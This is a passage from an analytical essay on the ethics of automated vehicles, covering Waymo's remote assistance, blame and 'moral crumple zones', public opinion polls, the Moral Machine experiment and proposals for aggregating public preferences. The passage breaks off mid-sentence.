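No company would disclose how often its assistants intervene, but Waymo's figures put an upper limit on the time they could spend doing so. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet completes more than 400,000 rides in that time, which leaves at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride. That is far too little to drive the cars remotely, but enough to answer a question or two on every trip. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers.

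Markey's office worries about signal delay, and about the half of Waymo's assistants who work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. The office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when Waymo's assistants take "a matter of seconds" to answer and the car keeps control of its own braking. It matters more for Tesla, the only one of the seven that described letting its staff take over the driving in service, and Tesla gave no figure. (Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February had used it only in training.)

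The assistants' working conditions probably affect their judgment more than the distance does. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo assesses its assistants on the accuracy and speed of their answers, which gives them a reason to hurry.

According to Markey's office, every company gave an assurance that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin school-bus incident of January 2026, in which a Waymo car acted on an assistant's wrong answer, is good evidence against relying on these assurances. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but there is no sign of either problem in the NTSB's preliminary findings. The assistant was in Michigan, and the car had already stopped when it sent the question.

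Public bodies have since published figures on the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's assistants fell behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although it had published approximate figures for both two weeks earlier.

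In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance. California regulated it in April 2026. Companies must now train and certify their remote assistants, who need a driving licence, which can be foreign. Companies must also describe their response times and average and maximum signal delays to the state. Since July, they have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That rule would have helped the dispatcher on hold, but it does not cover requests from the cars, and those requests caused the backlog.

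### Whether a person in the loop settles the values

A supporter of human oversight could argue that engineers do not have to write disputed values into the software, so long as a person makes the disputed decisions. The argument is that people disagree about moral rules and engineers cannot foresee every situation, but a person can judge each situation on its merits.

Keeping a human in the loop works only if the person has enough time to decide. A remote assistant can consider whether a stopped car should cross a double line to pass a van, but has no time to do so when a child runs into the road. Waymo says its requests for remote help are not designed for avoiding collisions. The values that guide a car in fast-moving scenes therefore have to be built into its software beforehand.

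The person in the loop also has to know enough about the situation. In Austin, the car sent a yes-or-no question about the bus. An assistant's answer to such a question settles a fact, and the software then applies its own ranking of values to that fact. Engineers also decide how uncertain the software must be before it sends a question. If the software is wrong but not uncertain enough to send one, nobody gets the chance to correct it.

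Finally, the person has to represent the people at risk, or at least treat them fairly. A supervising driver is protected by the car and wants to reach a destination, so a cyclist has reason to doubt the driver's impartiality. A remote assistant has no trip to finish but works for the company whose cars are holding up traffic, and is no more accountable to the cyclist than the driver is.

Judges are a weak precedent for remote assistants. We accept a judge's decisions even though the judge represents neither side in a case, but judges apply public rules, give reasons and face appeals. Remote assistants follow either their own values, in which case a cyclist's safety depends on who happens to answer, or the company's instructions. In the second case, the company has still chosen the values in advance, and has put them in a training manual that outsiders cannot read.

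Human drivers are not impartial or well informed either. Five of them passed the same school bus in Austin. Remote assistants may well do better than the average driver when the car can wait, so the comparison is a fair defence of employing them. But it does not show that a company can avoid choosing values by doing so.

### Who takes the blame

A person in the loop can end up protecting the company instead of the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish objects that the operator often had too little control to prevent it.

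In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

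Vasquez is a difficult example for Elish because a driver who was watching the road might have prevented the death. One reply to Elish is that some operators deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases with drunk driving, where a person who can no longer drive safely is still responsible for having chosen to drink. A safety driver who picks up a phone has made a similar choice. But they also hold that when operators are unable to do their job through no fault of their own, responsibility passes back to the people who designed or maintained the system. In Tempe, the evidence supports blaming both the driver and the company, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

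Another reply is to keep people in the loop but blame them only to the extent that they have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible for what they could not control is unfair and hard to enforce. *Meaningful human control* (2021) turns this idea into a design principle that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Lawmakers can do part of this by assigning responsibility to companies, as Britain and China have begun to do in different ways.

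Even then, a company can pass the blame down to its staff. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the assistant returns to live work. This is a sensible way to prevent the assistant from repeating the error, but it doesn't fix software that let a single wrong answer send a car past a school bus. The company could instead require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

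To tell the two kinds of failure apart, investigators could ask whether other competent, alert people would have prevented the accident with the same information and time. If a car gives two seconds' warning and drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to react, many will react too late, and punishing the one who was aboard will not prevent similar accidents.

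## What the public thinks and how it is measured

Researchers have asked the public directly because neither engineers nor remote assistants represent the people whom a car puts at risk. Polls about automated vehicles tend not to distinguish between willingness to ride, the level of safety people demand, and moral judgment about how the car should act. A person's view on one of these may not indicate their view on the others. For example, a cyclist may have a firm opinion on how much room an automated car should leave them but no plans to ride in one.

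### Willingness to ride

Most Americans say they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Few people of any age, income or region said they would be comfortable.

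YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* finds Britons the most wary of the eight populations, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In January 2026, YouGov asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads". Apparently 62% said they should not, 20% said they should, and 18% were undecided. If both polls are right, at least a tenth of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars but would not ban them.

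Smaller polls by YouGov asked about driverless taxis in particular:

| | US (1,002 adults) | Britain (1,000 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no trust in driverless taxis | 74% | 79% |
| Not comfortable riding in one under any circumstances | 53% | 59% |
| Would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience | 78% | 85% |

Only 3% of Britons told YouGov that they would trust a driverless taxi "a great deal". The question about price compares taxis that differ only in whether they have a human driver, a choice real passengers seldom face. Chinese robotaxi users, for example, told researchers that low prices had helped persuade them to try the service.

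Similar questions can get quite different answers. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the market research firm GWI, reports that 17% of Americans would be very or extremely comfortable riding in a fully automated car, compared with 7% in Pew's poll. GWI's figure is 21% worldwide and 30% in California, where Waymo's cars are a common sight. GWI may have sampled different kinds of people than Pew did, so the gap between the two polls is not evidence that opinion has changed.

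News reports can also misstate what a survey measured. The carmaker XPeng commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 people in six European countries. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* also reports that 63% of people in Spain and 34% in the UK would travel in an autonomous car. If the countries had samples of similar size, these figures are inconsistent with the overall 13%. Even if nobody in the other four countries would get in, the average would be (63 + 34) ÷ 6, or about 16%. Autonomous Vehicle International gives the same 63% and 34% as the shares who trust "AI in cars", which is probably what those figures measure. Someone can trust automatic emergency braking but still refuse to ride in a driverless car.

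Most people answering these polls have never ridden in a driverless car. Pew found that 5% of US adults had done so. TBD National Center, a research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 adults and put the figure at 7%, although 81% knew that companies offered such rides. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may reassure people, but people who feel comfortable are also more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

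### The level of safety people demand

A person's discomfort with driverless cars does not show how safe a car would have to be before they accepted it. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Only 9% considered cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A question that asked only whether the cars were safe would have mixed these two judgments.

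The low rating for crashes conflicts with Waymo's claim to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Residents may not have heard the claim or may not believe it. The researchers suggest that residents may instead distrust the human drivers around the car.

None of this measures how much safety people demand. Suppose a robotaxi crashes half as often as a human driver. A woman refuses to ride because she does not believe the figure, while her brother believes it but wants a tenth as many crashes. Both tell a pollster they are uncomfortable. Better evidence might change her mind, but her brother would stay uncomfortable until the software improved. To tell them apart, the pollster would have to state a crash rate and ask whether it was low enough.

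The answer would probably still depend on how the pollster presented the rate. In November 2021, Tolmeijer and colleagues gave 406 people six descriptions of automated vehicles, all based on real data, and asked how likely they were to use each vehicle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 after neutral technical information, 0.43 after information about crashes, and 0.69 after information about benefits and human drivers' crashes. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, so some of the final rise may be due to reading more about the cars. Even so, a measure of public demand is a weak basis for a safety standard if it changes this much within one questionnaire.

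According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars today but tend to think they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. So their discomfort may be a judgment about current software rather than a lasting objection.

### The social dilemma of 2016

A person can also approve of how a car would act and still not want to own it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), using about 2,000 responses to online questionnaires. Li, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), which describes the scenes. In a typical scene, you are riding in an automated vehicle when pedestrians suddenly appear ahead. The car can stay on course and kill them, or swerve into an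 obstacle and kill you. The number of pedestrians varied from one to 100, and some versions put a colleague, a relative or a child in the car with you.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) summarize the main results in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. When asked about the morality of such crashes, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy from 1 to 100, a car that protected them and their family scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them had a median score of 19. Participants also said they would be less likely to buy an automated vehicle if the government required it to minimize deaths.

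A hypothetical example shows why this is a dilemma. In a town of a million people, everyone owns a car and walks about equally often. Ten times a year, a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. If every car minimizes deaths, ten people die each year, so each resident's risk of death is 10 in a million. A resident who switches to a car that protects its passenger reduces her own risk almost to zero. But if everyone switches, 30 people die each year and each resident's risk rises to 30 in a million. Switching lowers a resident's own risk whatever the others do, yet everyone is at greater risk when all switch than when none do.

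The evidence about which cars people would buy is weaker than the arithmetic behind the dilemma. Participants were predicting their choices about a product that did not exist, and even the protective car scored only 50 out of 100. Most people who use driverless cars today hire a robotaxi and do not choose how it weighs lives. But the conflict remains, because a robotaxi company still has a commercial reason to favor its paying passengers.

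Li and colleagues conclude from the same data that cars should follow "common principles" of protecting children, the majority and people who obey the law, with priorities that change from scene to scene. "Common" overstates the agreement, since 24% of participants did not share the preference for saving the most lives.

### How the Moral Machine worked

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were also on the team behind the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages. Each dilemma showed a car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

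A session contained 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested differences between the groups in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The site also randomly varied whether a group would die if the car stayed on course, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The design allowed about 26 million different dilemmas.

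Together these make nine factors. On average, visitors preferred to spare or choose the following, from the strongest preference to the weakest:

1. Humans over pets
2. More lives over fewer
3. The young over the old
4. People crossing legally over people crossing illegally
5. People of higher social status over people of lower status
6. Fit people over large people
7. Women over men
8. Pedestrians over passengers
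9. Staying on course over swerving

Awad and colleagues treat the first three as possible building blocks for machine ethics, even if policymakers reject them. They consider the last two too weak to matter much for policy.

### From forced choices to an average effect

The researchers measured each preference as an average marginal component effect, the same kind of difference that Takemoto later calculated for language models. For age, it is

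effect = probability that the young are spared − probability that the old are spared

Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 for age, meaning that the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. In each dilemma one group is spared and the other dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The young were therefore spared in (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or about 74.5%, of the choices, and the old in about 25.5%. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

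A single choice reveals little, because a visitor who saves a girl may be sparing the young, sparing females or obeying the traffic signal. Random variation across millions of dilemmas solves this problem. Young and old people are passengers about equally often and stand in the path of the swerving car about equally often, so the effects of these other features cancel out. The site showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than those with them, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for that.

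The ranking of the nine effects is less reliable than the effects themselves, because it depends on which groups the site paired. An age dilemma always paired younger people with older ones. When the researchers measured the effect of crossing legally, the two groups also differed in some other way, such as age or number, and that difference may often have decided the choice. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas between similar groups but left them out of the main results to keep the comparisons consistent. They expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status, and increase the effect of crossing legally. The effect of age would then be about 0.25, and crossing legally would probably rank above being young.

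### Three clusters of countries

To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, as well as France and some territories with French influence.

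The table shows how far countries differ on three of the preferences. The ranges are approximate because they come from the paper's plots.

| Preference | Effect across countries | Share of choices that spared this group | Regional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 62% to 73% | Similar in all three clusters |
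| Executives over homeless people | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |

Countries differ mostly in how strongly they prefer one group over another, not in which group they prefer. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* ranks Canada 29th, the UK 34th and South Africa 38th for sparing the young. Such ranks exaggerate the differences between countries when most lie within about ten percentage points of one another.

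The preference for sparing people who cross legally is similar across the three clusters but varies between countries within each cluster. It tends to be stronger in countries with better laws and institutions. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's rule-of-law score is associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing legal crossers. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions see rules broken more often and so tolerate it more.

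Other patterns fit what researchers know about these societies. Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about saving the greater number, and those in collectivistic cultures, which stress respect for older people, cared less about sparing the young. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents gave more weight to social status. Awad and colleagues note that this link with inequality may partly reflect who took part, since people of higher status were probably overrepresented, especially in unequal countries.

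The clusters warrant some caution. Before grouping the countries, the researchers converted each effect into a standardized score, which measures how far a country is from the average on that factor. As a result, a small disagreement about swerving has as much influence on the clusters as a much larger one about status. The regional labels are also approximate. When the researchers divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, Brazil joined Poland and Russia, and Vietnam joined the United States and Britain.

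Standardized scores are easy to misread. Savulescu and colleagues write that people in Eastern regions had a weaker preference for the young than for people obeying the law. They may have compared standardized scores for two different factors, but such scores cannot show which preference is stronger. In unstandardized terms, the preference for the young is at least about 0.4 in nearly every country, and the preference for legal crossing seldom exceeds 0.45. Their claim could be true of a few countries but probably not of the region.

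### Who answered

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers who visited its website, not representative samples of their countries. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reply that this is roughly the population most interested in automated vehicles and most likely to adopt them early. But the cars also affect people who don't use them. A retired woman who crosses the road on foot has as much at stake as an early adopter, and she was unlikely to come across a viral website.

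Their statistical reply is better. They used US census data to reweight the American answers by age, sex, income and education. The five strongest preferences hardly changed and kept their order, so the surplus of young men did not produce the main American results. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. But reweighting assumes that an older woman who visited the site thinks like one who did not. The researchers also did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

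### What they were allowed to answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore a difference between two groups. A moderate preference held by everyone and a strong preference held by a minority can also produce the same average effect. Suppose 49% of visitors always spare the young, while the other 51% think age should make no difference and so spare the young half the time by chance. The young then survive in 49% + 25.5% = 74.5% of choices and the old in 25.5%, a difference of 0.49, which is the published effect. The average preference for the young could therefore be this strong even if most visitors wanted the car to ignore age.

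Awad and colleagues point out that visitors could follow any rule they liked, including "let the car always go onward". They are right that the site did not force anyone to discriminate, because a visitor who followed this rule would have added nothing to the effect of age. But the published averages do not show how many visitors did this. A single session is also weak evidence of whether a visitor ignored age, because it contained only two dilemmas about age, and a visitor who ignored age would have spared the young in both a quarter of the time.

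Tolmeijer and colleagues tested a different questionnaire format with 406 participants. Participants could choose to have a car swerve, sparing the pedestrians and endangering its passengers, choose to have it continue, or say they had no preference. The researchers varied the number of people and the traffic light. A red light for the car meant that the pedestrians were crossing legally.

| Pedestrians compared with passengers | Car's light | Swerve | Continue | No preference |
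|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Red | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| More | Green | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Equal | Red | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| Equal | Green | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Fewer | Red | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Fewer | Green | 46% | 34% | 20% |

Participants favored saving larger groups and people who obeyed the signal, as in the Moral Machine. But they had no preference in almost one in five answers, and nothing about the scene predicted which answers these would be. A website that forces a choice would have counted them as support for one side or the other.

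A person who wants the car to ignore age, or to choose at random, has a definite view about fairness, which is different from having no preference. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan came closer to offering an equal-treatment answer when they included a car that chose at random in one of their scenarios. A survey meant to find out whether people reject discrimination needs to offer "no preference" and "equal treatment" as separate answers.

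The two surveys also differ on pedestrians. Sparing them was one of the weakest preferences in the Moral Machine, but Tolmeijer's participants chose it in 62.5% of cases and rejected it in 18.6%. Almost half would have endangered a larger number of passengers to spare pedestrians who were crossing against the signal. Tolmeijer's smaller survey used simpler scenes, without executives, athletes or dogs, and recruited paid participants online. The results don't show whether the format or the sample caused the difference, but an engineer deciding how to treat pedestrians would draw opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

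Smaller details of format also affect people's answers. In the Moral Machine, the effects were larger when visitors had opened a written description of the scene, perhaps because some had not recognized the characters from the pictures. Tolmeijer and colleagues gave half their participants only 15 seconds to answer. These participants chose to swerve in 64% of cases, compared with 61% for those with unlimited time, a small difference in the direction the researchers expected. They found no difference between people who saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, perhaps because a still picture does not make people feel endangered. An earlier study in virtual reality had found that people in the pedestrian's position were more inclined to protect themselves.

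### Certain deaths and uncertain ones

The Moral Machine presented each character's death or survival as certain, an assumption that critics of trolley dilemmas reject. Awad and colleagues say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. Their results might still apply to real driving if people judge a possible death much as they judge a certain one.

Tolmeijer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants wanted an automated vehicle to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not that would do the most good. Their judgments varied more when they knew the probabilities. More drivers favored swerving when the probabilities were unknown.

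This suggests that people choose a simple rule when they cannot work out the consequences. That rule is also close to what careful drivers learn, and other road users can anticipate it. The Moral Machine could not detect this preference because the brakes had failed in every scenario. Tolmeijer and colleagues also deliberately ruled out an emergency stop. Both surveys therefore describe what people want when stopping, which many of them would have chosen, is not an option.

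### Attributes a car cannot or should not use

Cars cannot reliably tell an executive from a homeless person, and in a real emergency they may not have time to classify everyone ahead. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that the law prohibits using attributes such as gender and social status. Savulescu and colleagues quote the philosopher John Harris, who calls the Moral Machine "useless" and the idea of using such preferences to decide who dies "outrageous in the extreme".

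Savulescu and colleagues argue that the strength of a public preference cannot be enough to justify programming it into a car. Smaller studies have found that many people favor compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race or disability. If the Moral Machine had included ethnicity, respondents might well have shown a strong preference for their own group, and no one should program that preference into a car, however strong it was.

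Awad and colleagues largely agree. They write that they are not suggesting automated vehicles should discriminate on any of these grounds, and that public opinion need not be the main arbiter of policy. They think policymakers should know public opinion so that they can prepare for the reaction when they go against it. A German ethics commission had already ruled out distinctions by age in 2017, and Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash if a car then sacrifices children. This is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but it is weaker for social status, because people's bias in favor of the rich was already known before the study collected 40 million decisions.

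Children may be a special case, because a car can sometimes detect them and can treat them differently without ranking lives. They run into the road more unpredictably than adults do. A planner that slows down more for a child at the kerb is responding to a higher probability of a collision, and it would do the same for an equally unpredictable adult.

### Disagreement within and between countries

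The Moral Machine data suggest that much more of the disagreement is within countries than between them, although press coverage concentrated on differences between East and West. In a country where 70% of choices spare the young, which is near the low end of the range, two choices picked at random will differ 42% of the time. In a country near the high end, where 80% of choices spare the young, they will differ 32% of the time. If one choice is picked from each country, the two will differ 38% of the time, only one percentage point above the average for pairs within a country.

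Countries vary more on social status. The same calculation with 60% and 75% shows that two people from the same country would disagree about 43% of the time, compared with 45% for two people from different countries. Knowing where someone lives therefore helps very little in predicting their choice.

The calculation overstates how much individuals disagree, because visitors saw different dilemmas. A person who favors the young may still spare an old man crossing legally over a teenager crossing illegally, and may answer differently on another day. Surveys that show everyone the same scenes avoid the problem of different dilemmas. In Tolmeijer's survey, when equal numbers were at risk and the car had a green light, 57% wanted it to swerve, 23% wanted it to continue and 20% had no preference. Those participants may have come from several countries, but the survey behind the Munich planner's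 weights, whose participants were mostly from Germany, also found wide disagreement about how to divide risk.

Demographic differences do not explain the division either. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and MIT News reports that preferences did not differ markedly by any of these traits. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, and women did so a little more strongly. Two neighbours of the same age, income and politics may still disagree about as much as two strangers.

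These judgments also date from a time when almost nobody had shared a road with a driverless car. Awad and colleagues thought preferences might change once the cars began making such decisions and people died as a result, and they offered their data as a baseline for measuring any change. Even if preferences have not changed, a manufacturer that adjusted its cars to each country's average would remove very little of the disagreement, because most of it is between people in the same country.

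## Whether and how a divided public can settle the design

Neighbours who disagree about how a car should treat pedestrians still have to share a street with the same cars. If public opinion is to guide the design, somebody has to combine their views into one decision, a step that researchers call aggregation. The argument for trying has three premises:

1. Automated vehicles impose risk on everyone who uses or lives near the road.
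2. People exposed to a risk deserve a say in how large it is and who bears it.
3. Surveys express that say.

Autonomous vehicles impose risk on everyone, but very unevenly. A national survey gives the same weight to a woman who cycles to work every day and a man who goes everywhere by car. Its average mostly reflects the views of people who are protected by a vehicle.

The claim that exposed people deserve a say is the strongest of the three. Savulescu and colleagues add the political argument that laws in a liberal democracy are legitimate only if the public had some part in making them. But voters can play that part by electing representatives who then pass an unpopular law. Savulescu and colleagues therefore treat a policy's fit with public preferences as a reason for it that other reasons can outweigh.

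The claim that surveys give people a say is the weakest. Respondents answer questions that somebody else chose, give no reasons, hear no objections and usually don't know that their answers might help program a car. Their answers also depend on the options offered. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, cite a follow-up to the Moral Machine in which about 40% of respondents chose to treat the two groups equally once the researchers offered that option. People may also act differently from how they answer. Savulescu and colleagues mention experiments with virtual reality and with animals in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than answers to written dilemmas suggest. Surveys are good evidence of what people care about, but answering one is a poor substitute for taking part in a decision.

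### Filtering public preferences through moral theory

Even a perfect survey could reveal a preference that nobody should program into a car. Savulescu and colleagues point out that nearly everyone in some past societies accepted the subordination of women. They also cite a study of emergency care in which participants always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Disabled people are a minority, so they could not outvote such a preference.

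Savulescu and colleagues also reject relying on moral theory instead of the public's views. Moral theories conflict, so officials could pick whichever one suited them. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose judgments shift with the wording of a question much as other people's do.

Their own proposal is "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". Reflective equilibrium is a method associated with Rawls, in which a person adjusts their general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgments and ends with a policy. Researchers first screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on wording or mood, check that the sample represents the population and, where possible, compare what people say with what they do. A panel of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and citizens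 then compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. The panel rejects a preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. A preference that fits several theories is a strong candidate for policy. Where the theories conflict with each other, the panel gives public opinion more weight.

Savulescu and colleagues try this with three theories on three of the Moral Machine preferences and on the preference about disability. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the most total well-being. Contractualism, as they use it, favors what people would choose if they did not know who in the scene they would be. Their Kantian view requires equal treatment and forbids sacrificing one person's rights for other people's benefit.

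| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save non-disabled people | Depends how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Against | Inconclusive |

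The method works best on whether a person's sex should count, where all three theories agree with each other and disagree with the public. It is less convincing on whether to save the greater number. Strictly equal treatment would mean tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five, and only two of 109 participants in a study of intensive care chose to do that. Savulescu and colleagues set the Kantian view aside here partly because so few people share it, so public opinion helps decide which theories can overrule it. Reflective equilibrium allows theories and public opinion to be revised in light of each other, but this gives a minority less protection if the theory that would protect it is unpopular.

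The screening was also lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's results as global preferences partly because the sample was huge, but a sample's size doesn't remove the bias that can come from relying on volunteers. They also write that reading a description of the scene made no difference to visitors' answers, but Awad and colleagues' results contradict this.

Everyday driving poses a harder problem for the method. Suppose a reliable survey finds that most people would let a car pass a cyclist closely to save its passengers eight seconds. A utilitarian would weigh the time saved against the injuries and might agree. A contractualist who might turn out to be the cyclist could go either way, depending on how much risk they would accept to save eight seconds. A Kantian would probably object to endangering one person for another's convenience. When the theories disagree,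 the method gives public opinion more weight. But most of the public travels by car and gains from the close pass, so the majority would have the most influence in a case where it has an interest of its own. Savulescu and colleagues do suggest that the panel include marginalized groups and the people most affected by the decision, and for a question like this one, that safeguard may matter more than the theories.

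They also want someone to collect the decisions cars actually make and check whether those decisions make moral sense. This would be useful no matter who chose the values, because a learned system may not behave as its designers intended.

### Two cultures and a border

The filter assumes that the same moral theories can judge preferences everywhere. In *The Relativistic Car*, Pölzler (2021) asks what would follow if they could not. Moral universalism holds that one true morality applies to everyone, whatever they believe. In the simple version of moral relativism that Pölzler discusses, the moral beliefs of a society or culture determine what is right there.

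Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing legally. Most people in culture A think it should hit the boy, and most people in culture B think it should hit the adult. If universalism is true, the cultures cannot both be right, and the car should make the same choice in both places. If relativism is true, neither culture is mistaken, so the car should hit the boy in A and the adult in B, changing its priorities when it crosses the border. The car should follow the beliefs of the place where it is driving, not those of its manufacturer's culture, because its programming can determine whether people there live or die.

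Pölzler gives the example of a car that drives from Russia, in the Moral Machine's Western cluster, into China, in the Eastern one. Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave less weight to youth, so the car should give less weight to a boy's youth once it reaches China. But respondents in nearly every country favored the young on average, so a car that followed the local majority would make the same choice in both countries whenever age was the only difference. The new weight would matter only when age competed with something else, such as whether the boy was crossing legally.

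A relativist also has to say what a culture is. It could be a cluster of dozens of countries or a single region. If regions as small as Bavaria or South Carolina count, a car might need hundreds of settings. Pölzler adds that relativists must decide how large a majority has to be, and whether gut reactions count or only considered beliefs. Setting the size of the majority is a serious difficulty because people within countries disagree so much. If a country splits 52% to 48%, simple relativism implies that the 48% are wrong because they are fewer.

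Pölzler argues for taking relativism seriously because it seems implausible that whole cultures could be badly mistaken about morality, and because in some studies most participants thought both sides of a moral disagreement could be right. Neither argument is strong. Whole societies accepted slavery, and most people now think those societies were mistaken. The studies show what people think about moral truth, and people could be wrong about that too.

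The better arguments for making automated vehicles follow local beliefs are practical. People may accept the vehicles sooner, and a few manufacturing countries would not be imposing their views on everyone else. Cars within one society would still behave alike, so they could coordinate in a crash.

Software that changes whenever opinion changes also gives people more chances to tamper with it unnoticed. Udo Di Fabio, who led Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, worried that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. If most people in a society wanted cars to favor white people, simple relativism would imply that the cars should do so. To avoid this, Pölzler prefers a version of relativism in which human nature sets some limits that no culture can override, which brings back part of universalism. Pölzler argues that the relativistic car deserves more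 study while philosophers remain uncertain, but does not endorse it.

Pölzler describes universalist cars as behaving in roughly the same way everywhere, within local law. But the same principle can require different conduct in different places. "Do not surprise other road users" might require a car to edge over the centre line where drivers expect it and to wait where they do not. A universalist can also believe that each country has a right to make its own traffic rules, including mistaken ones. A manufacturer can therefore change a car's settings at a border without deciding whether relativism is true. But a universalist, unlike a relativist, cannot treat a local majority as proof that a setting is right.

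### Letting models of voters vote

Inside a single country, somebody still has to combine the opinions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that does this with Moral Machine data. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes and say which they prefer.
2. A program learns a model of each person's preferences.
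3. The program averages the models into one.
4. In an emergency, the car uses the average model to score the outcomes still open to it and picks the highest.

The team meant this as a last resort, for cases that neither the car's technology nor the law resolves.

The models are simple. Each outcome x is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes it involves and whether they are pedestrians. Each voter has a list of 23 weights, β, and the voter's score for an outcome is the sum of each number times its weight, written β·x. The model then gives

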